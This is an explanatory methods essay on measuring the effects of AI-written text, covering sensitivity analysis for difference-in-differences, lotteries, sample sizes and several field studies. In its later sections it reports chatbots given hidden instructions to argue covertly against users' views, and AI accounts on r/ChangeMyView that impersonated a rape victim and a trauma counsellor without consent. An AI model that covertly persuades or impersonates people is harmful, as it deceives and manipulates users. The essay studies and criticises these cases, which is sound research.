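Bach, Klaassen and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Treatment Effects in Difference-in-Differences Models using Riesz Representation*, start from a possible cause of the drift. They assume that trends would be parallel if the analyst could adjust for some missing fact about each user, such as whether the user had seen the river story before the appeal. Leaving this fact out biases the estimate only if it predicts both who reads and how posting changes. The bias is at most

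S × √(share of variation explained × rise in the average odds of reading)

The share of variation explained is the fraction of the otherwise unexplained variation in users' posting changes that the missing fact accounts for. The odds of reading are the probability of reading divided by the probability of not reading. The rise is the proportional increase in users' average odds when the analyst adds the missing fact to the recorded facts used to predict reading. The analyst calculates the scale S from the data.

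Suppose there are 1,000 readers and 9,000 non-readers, and changes in weekly posting have an SD of 3.6 within each group, which gives the standard error of 0.12. With no recorded characteristics to adjust for, S is the SD divided by √(p × (1 − p)), where p is the share of users who read. Here p is 0.1, so S is 3.6 ÷ 0.3 = 12.

If a fifth of users saw the river story, and 30% of them read the appeal compared with 5% of everyone else, then 60% of readers saw the story but only 16% of non-readers did. If the story alone made people write about 1.1 more posts, it would produce the whole estimate of 0.5. Yet it would explain just 1.4% of the variation in posting changes and raise the average odds of reading by 15%. The formula gives a maximum bias of 12 × √(0.014 × 0.15) = 0.55, slightly above the actual bias because it assumes the worst possible overlap between the two relationships.

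Bach and colleagues summarise the result with a robustness value, which is how strong a cause must be to reduce the estimate to zero if it scores equally on both measures. They first convert the odds measure to a scale from 0 to 1 so that the two can be compared. In the boycott example the robustness value is about 4%. A cause can therefore overturn the estimate while explaining very little of the variation in individual users' posting, most of which has other causes.

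The analyst can judge whether a hidden cause of that strength is plausible by leaving out a recorded characteristic, such as membership of an activist forum, and measuring how much it would have explained. The hidden cause may not be of similar strength, however. The analyst can also calculate robustness values for placebo estimates from earlier periods.

Bach and colleagues did both for the UK's introduction of a national minimum wage in 1999, using data on 337 firms. They estimated that the minimum wage reduced profit margins by 2.1 percentage points in the first year. The robustness value was 8.76%, well above the largest value from the earlier periods, 2.56%. But a hidden cause with a strength of only 1.81% would make the estimate statistically insignificant. So a hidden cause as strong as the largest earlier disturbance would reduce the estimated fall to 1.5 points, which could be due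 to chance.

### What the researcher has to judge

| Method | Judgement it requires | Can it work without a trend before exposure? |
|---|---|---|
| Relative magnitudes | How the shocks at exposure compare in size with earlier ones | No |
| Smoothness | How quickly a slow-moving difference can change course | No |
| Trend subtraction | Whether the drift would have continued in a straight line | No |
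| Unmeasured cause | How well a missing fact predicts both reading and changes in posting | Yes |

For a boycott appeal, the smoothness restriction is usually the least suitable, because breaking news and personal experiences don't follow a smooth path. Relative magnitudes fit irregular events better. The unmeasured-cause method is useful when the analyst can name a likely cause, since there may be evidence on how many people saw the river story and how they reacted. However, it assumes that adjusting for the unmeasured cause would make the trends parallel, an assumption Rambachan and Roth's method doesn't need.

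Calculating all the breakdown values and reporting only the most reassuring one is the same mistake as trying comparison groups until one passes a trend check. It is better to choose the method before seeing the results, based on the suspected cause of the hidden difference.

### Whether earlier drift is a good yardstick

Critics can fairly object that M is arbitrary. Rambachan and Roth suggest M = 1 as a natural benchmark when there are about as many periods before exposure as after it, but nothing in the data shows that the later drift stayed within that limit. The breakdown value also depends on which earlier weeks the analyst includes. If an old scandal had widened the gap by 0.3 in one earlier week, adding that week would reduce the boycott example's breakdown value from 5 to 1.7, even though week 0 is unchanged.

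A more serious problem is that neither earlier drift nor a placebo period can detect an event that first appears in week 0. An unusually stable gap before the appeal even makes the result look stronger. If the gap had never changed before the appeal, the largest earlier drift would be zero. Without sampling error, every value of M would then give an effect of exactly 0.5, even if the river story accounted for all of it.

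Roth and colleagues repeat an example from Kahn-Lang and Lang that shows how misleading parallel trends before an event can be. Boys' and girls' average heights rise in parallel until about age 13 and then diverge. Because boys have bar mitzvahs at 13, comparing the two trends could wrongly suggest that bar mitzvahs make boys taller. A relative-magnitude analysis would give this false effect a very high breakdown value.

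*Beyond Pretrends* (Leavitt, 2026) proposes a yardstick that also accounts for how the comparison group changed after exposure. Suppose both groups' posting had risen by 0.1 every week, and then in week 0 it rose by 0.6 among non-readers and 1.1 among readers. The earlier trends are parallel, and difference-in-differences gives an effect of 0.5. That estimate assumes that whatever event caused the larger rise among non-readers in week 0 would have affected readers equally. If readers' posting would have risen by only the usual 0.1 without exposure, the effect would be 1.1 − 0.1 = 1.0. The event added 0.5 to non-readers' usual rise. If it would have added twice as much to readers' usual rise, the effect would be 1.1 − (0.1 + 1.0) = 0.

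Leavitt compares the non-readers' change in week 0 with other reasonable predictions, such as the readers' own earlier change, and limits the hidden drift to a multiple of the largest disagreement. Here the disagreement is 0.5, so a multiple of one gives a range of 0 to 1.0. This is an improvement when news reaches everyone, but it can't detect an event that affects only the people who go on to read, because the non-readers then post as usual.

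Mikhaeil and Harshaw object that using earlier drift to limit later drift is itself an assumption. Small past differences suggest that the same forces drive both groups, which makes the limit believable. Large ones suggest that the groups respond to different things, so even a limit set at a generous multiple of the earlier drift may be too small. Mikhaeil and Harshaw would then report no estimate, whereas Rambachan and Roth would report a wide range. The wide range is more informative if the limit holds, but it could give false reassurance if it doesn't.

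Nobody has to settle on one value of M, which is the best reply to the charge that the choice is arbitrary. Roth and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely report the breakdown value alongside the event-study plot and discuss what else might have changed at the time. Readers can then judge for themselves. The French tax cut, for example, coincided with a deep recession. A reader can reject the finding if they think the recession could have affected restaurants, relative to other firms, more than twice as much as any earlier shock, and accept it otherwise.

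This reply works less well for a live platform. Few people outside the company know when a feed's ranking changed, whereas most people know when there was a recession, and nobody has a record of every user's private reasons for reading. A breakdown value also isn't a probability, and a value of 5 in one study may be weaker evidence than a value of 2 in another if the first study's earlier weeks were unusually quiet. The value is easier to judge in ordinary units. In the boycott example, researchers could report that a hidden rise of 0.5 posts per reader would erase the effect, and compare this with how much the gap grew the last time the company was in the news.

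Small effects have low breakdown values even when they are real. If the appeal had added only 0.05 posts, a drift half the size of the largest earlier one could explain the increase, and collecting data on more users would not change that.

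## Random assignment and staged releases of AI tools

Hidden drift is a threat because people choose what they read. If a lottery instead decides who can see a text, news such as the poisoned-river story raises boycott posts equally in both groups on average, even if it breaks in the week of exposure. A staged release can sometimes provide a similar comparison, when some users get an AI tool later than others for reasons unrelated to what they were about to do.

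### What a lottery measures

Suppose the platform in the boycott example picks 20,000 users and keeps the appeal out of the feeds of a randomly chosen half. Of the 10,000 who can see it, 1,000 read it. In week 0 those readers average 3.3 posts and the other 9,000 average 1.5, so the whole group averages 1.68. The 10,000 who can't see the appeal average 1.65.

The difference of 0.03 posts is the intent-to-treat effect, which is the effect of being offered the text, whether or not the person read it. Comparing the readers' 3.3 with the other group's 1.65 would reintroduce selection bias, because the group without the appeal includes both people who would have read it and people who would have scrolled past, and nobody can tell them apart.

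The intent-to-treat effect is small because it spreads the effect on 1,000 readers over 10,000 people. If the appeal affected only those who read it, the effect per person reached is 0.03 ÷ 0.1 = 0.3 posts. In general,

effect per person reached = intent-to-treat effect ÷ (share reached with the offer − share reached without it)

The subtraction allows for people who find the text elsewhere. The formula assumes that the offer changes behaviour only by getting people to read, and that nobody reads the text only because the platform withheld it. The result is the average effect of reading on people who read because of the offer. If nobody reads the text without the offer, this equals the average effect on all readers.

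### Eight weeks of covert argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, used a lottery with a chatbot that people could talk to about anything. They emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. After four weeks of ordinary use, software assigned 3,160 active participants at random to one of three conditions for the next eight weeks:

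- For 1,422 people, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against their existing view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everybody without conditions.
- Another 1,106 people had the same chatbot without those instructions.
- The remaining 632 also had the ordinary chatbot, but the final survey included one conversation in which a chatbot argued overtly against their view.

The hidden instructions allowed the chatbot to include a sentence or two of argument per conversation, and only when the topic was relevant, such as in a discussion of jobs or taxes. Participants chose what to talk about, so their habits affected whether they encountered the argument, but they were randomly assigned to a chatbot with or without the instructions.

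In the final survey, 2,566 people answered three questions about basic income, and the response rate was 81% in every group. Covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 SD towards the chatbot's side, with a 95% interval from just below zero to 0.069. One overt conversation moved them by 0.36 SD (0.31 to 0.41). On a proposal to pay every adult citizen $1,500 a month, these effects were equivalent to shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points.

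According to the chat logs, 44.4% of the covert group had at least one conversation in which the chatbot argued the assigned side, compared with about 1% of everybody else. Among people who answered the final survey, the difference was 51 percentage points, which Velez and colleagues used to estimate an effect of 0.068 SD (0.000 to 0.136) per person reached. Dividing 0.034 by the overall difference, 0.435, gives about 0.08 SD, but their estimate is better because the 0.034 also comes from people who answered the final survey.

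Both figures assume that the hidden instructions changed attitudes only through conversations that argued the assigned side, which may not be quite true. About 60% of the covert group had a conversation that at least mentioned basic income, and if the more even-handed mentions also moved people, 0.068 is too high. Both figures also assume that nobody had a conversation arguing the assigned side only because their chatbot lacked the instructions, which is easy to accept. The 0.068 is the combined effect of an average of about 2.7 conversations for each person reached.

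Low exposure explains only part of the gap between 0.034 and 0.36 SD. If the 51% of the covert group who were reached had moved as far as people did after an overt conversation, the group average would have moved by 0.51 × 0.36 = 0.18 SD, about five times the actual figure. The covert arguments were also much shorter, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the overt chat. In an earlier test on the same platform, paid participants discussed social media, and hidden instructions to stress its benefits moved their attitudes by 0.17 SD relative to instructions to be balanced. That effect shrank to 0.10 SD after three weeks and 0.03 SD after nine.

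Exposure would probably be even lower in ordinary use. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen any mention of basic income. The researchers then gave everyone an economics news story and suggested topics for conversation. Because all the groups got the same additions, the comparison remained fair, but they gave the hidden instructions more chances to take effect than there would otherwise have been. Participants also earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

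### How selection can return after a lottery

Selecting people by what they did after random assignment may make the comparison unfair. Velez and colleagues looked at the 24% of respondents whose conversations had offered an opening to bring up basic income in the 24 hours before they took the final survey. The estimate for this group was 0.099 SD, almost three times the overall figure.

Perhaps the argument worked but faded within days. However, the hidden instructions could have influenced who was still talking about money and jobs just before the survey, and Velez and colleagues warn against treating the estimate as causal. The bias is probably small, because people with and without the instructions had about 18 openings each over the eight weeks. Comparing covert participants who had discussed basic income with the entire control group would be much worse, since it would compare people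 who talk about economics with people who mostly don't.

It is safe to sort people by what they did before the lottery. The researchers replayed conversations from the first four weeks under the hidden instructions to predict whose chatbot would find the most openings for persuasion. The third of participants with the most predicted openings later averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, and the third with the fewest averaged 0.78. The effect was no larger for people with more predicted openings, but this is only weak evidence that repetition doesn't help. If every conversation had had the same effect, the top third would have moved about 0.03 SD further than the bottom third, and the study was too small to detect that difference.

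These effects are all on attitudes. Attitudes did not reliably predict signatures across the petition trial's conditions, so there is no way to convert 0.034 SD into votes or posts. The only behaviour Velez and colleagues measured was use of the chatbot. People in the covert group said they were 0.11 SD less willing to keep using it, but they sent about as many messages as everyone else during the eight weeks.

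### How many people a trial needs

With n people in each of two groups, the standard error of the difference between their averages is SD × √(2 ÷ n). An estimate is statistically significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For a trial to have 80% power, the true effect has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. Rearranging gives

people per group = 2 × 2.8² × (SD ÷ effect)² ≈ 15.7 × (SD ÷ effect)²

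Detecting an effect of 0.36 SD requires about 121 people per group, while detecting one of 0.034 SD requires about 13,600. The second effect is about a tenth the size of the first but requires more than a hundred times as many people, because the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size.

Measuring people before the trial reduces these numbers. Much of the variation in any outcome comes from lasting differences between people, which earlier measurements can predict. An analyst can subtract each person's earlier level, as difference-in-differences does, or use a regression to adjust for it. For an effect of 0.034 SD, the number of people needed per group depends on how strongly the earlier and later measurements correlate:

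| Correlation between earlier and later outcome | Subtracting the earlier level | Adjusting by regression |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 19,000 | 12,400 |
| 0.5 | 13,600 | 10,200 |
| 0.7 | 8,100 | 6,900 |
| 0.9 | 2,700 | 2,600 |

When the correlation is below 0.5, subtracting the earlier measurement gives a less precise estimate than ignoring it, because the noise in that measurement outweighs the stable differences that subtraction removes. Regression avoids this by giving an unreliable measurement less weight. If any two weeks of posting correlate at 0.5, adjusting for the average of six earlier weeks instead of one reduces the required sample from 10,200 to about 7,800.

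Velez and colleagues adjusted for six earlier measures of each participant's view of basic income. This cut their standard error from about 0.040 SD, using the final answers alone, to 0.018 SD. Without the adjustment, they would have needed four or five times as many participants for the same precision. Even so, if the true effect is 0.034 SD, a repeat of the study would find it significant only about half the time on the usual two-sided test.

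Low exposure increases the required sample size even more. In the boycott example, changes in weekly posting have an SD of 3.6, so detecting an effect of 0.3 posts would take about 2,300 people per group if everybody offered the appeal read it. If one in ten reads it, the intent-to-treat effect is 0.03 posts, and the trial needs about 226,000 people per group. A large platform has that many users, but few academic researchers could recruit them.

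### A trial with toxic commenters

Trials that measure later behaviour on a live platform are rare. Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Taming toxic talk*, ran one on Reddit between August 2023 and April 2024, with the cooperation of moderators in seven communities. They invited 7,393 people to talk with a chatbot about how they behaved online. Moderators or their automatic filters had removed these people's comments, and a classifier had rated the comments as toxic. The invitation offered no payment, and 893 people (12%) agreed.

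After people agreed to talk, a lottery assigned 553 of them to a conversation with one of five versions of the chatbot, based on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and 340 to no conversation. Because both groups had agreed, willingness to talk can't explain a difference between them, but the results may not apply to the 88% who ignored the invitation.

Foote and colleagues compared what each person posted in the four weeks before the removal with the four weeks after it. They found no detectable effect on how toxic people's comments were, how much they commented, or how often moderators removed their comments. In the second of the study's two waves, they also found no effect on whether Reddit suspended the account. With both waves pooled, the estimated effect on average toxicity was almost exactly zero, with a margin of error of about 0.14 SD. The trial can therefore rule out a large improvement,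 but it would not have detected an effect the size of the one Velez and colleagues found.

People who reflected on their own behaviour while talking to the chatbot improved no more than others. This happened in about a fifth of the conversations, and one participant promised to "spread less toxicity online". People who had been more toxic beforehand were also more likely to be hostile to the chatbot, so any difference in outcomes between good and bad conversations would partly reflect how toxic people already were.

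In the first wave, people in the control group, who had no conversation, still commented less in the community that had removed their comment, by about half a standard deviation. Researchers who followed only the people who talked with the chatbot would have seen a similar drop and might have attributed it to the chatbot.

### The unauthorised experiment on r/ChangeMyView

Unlike Foote and colleagues, who asked both moderators and participants for permission, the University of Zurich researchers who posted covertly on r/ChangeMyView asked neither. Between November 2024 and March 2025, their AI accounts commented on 1,061 posts by people who had invited others to change their minds. *Can AI Change Your View?*, their anonymous summary of the results, reports how often these posters awarded a comment a "delta", the forum's mark for a changed view.

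The experiment randomly assigned each post one of three kinds of AI comment. Comments tailored to the author's inferred age, gender and politics earned a delta, the forum's marker for a changed view, 18% of the time. Untailored comments earned one 17% of the time, and comments in the forum's usual style 9%. Human comments earned one 3% of the time, but people chose which posts to comment on, and the AI accounts skipped posts that required recent knowledge. The comparison with human comments is therefore observational, unlike the randomised comparison between tailored and untailored comments.

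The randomised comparison covers only 478 of the 1,061 posts, because the researchers dropped every post that its author later deleted. If a comment's style affected whether the author deleted the post, the remaining posts are no longer comparable across styles. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, note that the public archive of comments doesn't identify which kind each one was, so outsiders cannot use it to repeat the analysis.

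People usually award a delta during the discussion, in a forum where conceding a good point is polite and expected, so deltas also don't measure what people do later.

The objections to the experiment were mainly about consent. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the accounts posed as people including a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. The researchers argued that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. The university called the risks minimal but gave the principal investigator a formal warning. The moderators replied that they gladly help researchers who ask first, and that manipulating members is different from observing them.

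The researchers had a point about disclosure, because people who know they may be talking to a persuasive AI are likely to be more guarded. But researchers can still run a trial with consent. Velez and colleagues told participants at the start that they might encounter persuasive material, without saying what or when. The warning may have reduced the effect somewhat, and requiring consent limits the results to people who agree to take part. A platform can also avoid adding any deception by withholding from a random group a text that is already circulating, since nobody then sees anything they wouldn't have seen anyway. The text's writers may still object to losing part of their audience.

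### A staged release on Change.org

Companies often withhold tools from some users for their own reasons. In October 2023, the petition site Change.org gave everyone in the United States, Britain and Canada a tool for drafting petitions with AI. Australians got it about ten weeks later because of internal logistics. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026) used this delay for a difference-in-differences analysis of 277,496 petitions, with Australia as the comparison.

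The tool changed the writing. The median petition became about 55 words longer, and petitions became more alike. Fourteen graduate students rated the persuasiveness of 417 sampled petitions, giving those from before the release 2.46 out of 5 and those from after it 3.12, a difference of 0.86 SD. This rating comparison does not subtract any change in Australia, so the difference may include other changes over the same period.

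The petitions did no better. The share that received a comment within 30 days fell by 1.11 percentage points relative to Australia (interval −4.12 to 1.90). The share that reached ten signatures fell by 4.65 points (−7.74 to −1.55), though an appendix table gives 5.20. This fall was no longer significant when Corpus and colleagues adjusted for characteristics of the petitions and their authors. The tool might have changed one of these, whether a petition named a decision-maker, so the adjustment could have removed part of a real effect. The evidence against a large improvement is therefore stronger than the evidence of harm.

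A staged release doesn't assign access at random, so the estimate still depends on parallel trends. Corpus and colleagues fitted a straight line to each group's results over more than a year before the release and found no significant difference in slope. They also ran a placebo test with a false release date in October 2022, the same season as the real release, and again found nothing significant.

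The placebo test leaves less time for drift to build up than the real analysis does. The midpoints of the real before and after periods are about 64 weeks apart, because the researchers left out six months in which Change.org was testing the tool. In the placebo, the gap is about half as long. A steady drift large enough to produce the whole 4.65-point fall would therefore have given a placebo estimate of about −2.4 points, which could easily have passed as chance.

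The weekly estimates also need careful interpretation. In most weeks after the release, the share of petitions with a comment was about 5 points lower than in the last week before testing began, but compared with the entire earlier period, it fell by only 1.11 points. The baseline week was probably unusual. Australians wrote only about 200 of these petitions a week, so the Australian share in any single week has a standard error of about 3 points from chance alone.

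Relying on one comparison country is a bigger problem, because anything that affected only Australian petitions in those ten weeks would look like an effect of the tool in the other countries. For example, Australia held a national referendum on an Indigenous advisory body on 14 October 2023. If that made Australians more willing to sign petitions, the tool would appear to have reduced signatures elsewhere. More petitions would not solve this, because the comparison petitions would still all come from one country in the same ten weeks.

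New Zealand and India also got the tool late, but Corpus and colleagues left them out of the main analysis because their earlier trends did not match those of the countries with access. Using the only one of the three countries that passed this check is reasonable, but Australia may have passed partly by luck. A synthetic control that combined all three countries gave results of similar size for the United States. This eases the concern about choosing Australia, but it does less to rule out distortion from events there if Australia had most of the weight.

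### Access, use and reading

Corpus and colleagues measured access to the tool, so their estimates are intent-to-treat effects for petition writers. Just before Australians got access, a classifier identified 58% of petitions in the other countries as AI-written. It also identified 18% of Australian petitions as AI-written, presumably because some Australians used general chatbots. Dividing the fall of 4.65 points by the 0.40 difference between these shares gives an average fall of almost 12 points for petitions that were AI-written because of the tool.

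That figure is hard to defend because it depends on the tool having affected only petitions written by people who used it. Petitions compete for attention, so a large number of similar texts could make it harder for any petition to stand out, including those that people wrote themselves. The tool may also have helped people finish half-hearted petitions that they would otherwise have abandoned, which would lower the average even if no petition did worse than before. The number of people writing petitions did not noticeably change, which is some evidence against this second explanation, but Change.org's public data don't show how many drafts people abandoned.

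The study also did not measure how many people read each petition. The number of signatures is the number of readers multiplied by the share who sign. If AI-written petitions had 20% fewer readers and a 10% higher signing rate, signatures would fall by 12%. Corpus and colleagues suggest that people may feel less attached to a petition that AI wrote for them, and so share it less. In that case the texts could be more persuasive, as the student raters thought, and still gather fewer signatures. The study therefore gives useful evidence about what happened when a platform adopted an AI writing tool, but very little about how AI-written text affects its readers.

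### Using a lottery to check difference-in-differences

Most AI-written texts will never be part of a trial, so it would be useful to know how wrong difference-in-differences tends to be when it is the only option. A platform can find out by running both analyses on the same users:

1. Record everybody's behaviour for several weeks.
2. Withhold the text from a random group and let everyone else come across it as usual.
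3. Calculate the effect per person reached from the lottery.
4. Set the withheld group aside and estimate the effect again by comparing readers with non-readers, using whatever matching and trend checks an outside researcher would use.
5. Subtract the lottery's answer from the difference-in-differences estimate.

In the boycott example, the lottery gives an effect of 0.3 posts and plain difference-in-differences gives 0.5, which is 0.2 too high. The lottery also lets us calculate C, the number of posts readers would have written without the appeal, as 3.3 − 0.3 = 3.0, whereas difference-in-differences assumes 2.8. The hidden drift in week 0 was therefore 0.2, twice the largest earlier weekly drift of 0.1, so a relative-magnitude range would have needed an M of at least 2 to include the true effect.

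A platform could learn little about the next text from one such comparison, but from a hundred it could learn how often an M of 1 or 2 would have been enough and whether analyses that passed a trend check had smaller errors. Those results would be a much better basis for choosing M than one study's earlier weeks. Gordon and colleagues made a similar comparison for Facebook adverts but did not test difference-in-differences.

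Researchers should fix the details of the observational analysis before they see the lottery's result. Otherwise, they may unintentionally choose the version whose result is closest to the lottery's.

Such a check needs many users. With 10,000 people in each group, the lottery's estimate of the effect on readers would have a standard error of about 0.5 posts, too large to reveal an error of 0.2. Measuring the error to within 0.1 posts would take about a million people per group if one in ten reads the appeal. The platform can reduce that number by holding the lottery only when the appeal is about to appear on someone's screen, which leaves out everyone who would never have come across it. If half of the remaining people read the appeal when they get the chance, about 41,000 per group would be enough.

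The lottery will also understate the effect if readers' posts prompt people in the withheld group to act. A platform can reduce this spillover by assigning whole communities together, but it will then need still more users.

Some of the data for such checks may already exist. Change.org ran A/B tests of its writing tool for about six months before the full release, and companies normally assign users to such tests at random. Corpus and colleagues had to discard those months because they couldn't see who had the tool. Change.org presumably has that information, so it could compare its test results with the difference-in-differences estimate for the same tool. Velez and colleagues could run a similar check on attitudes, since they have earlier answers, chat logs and lottery assignments for the same people.
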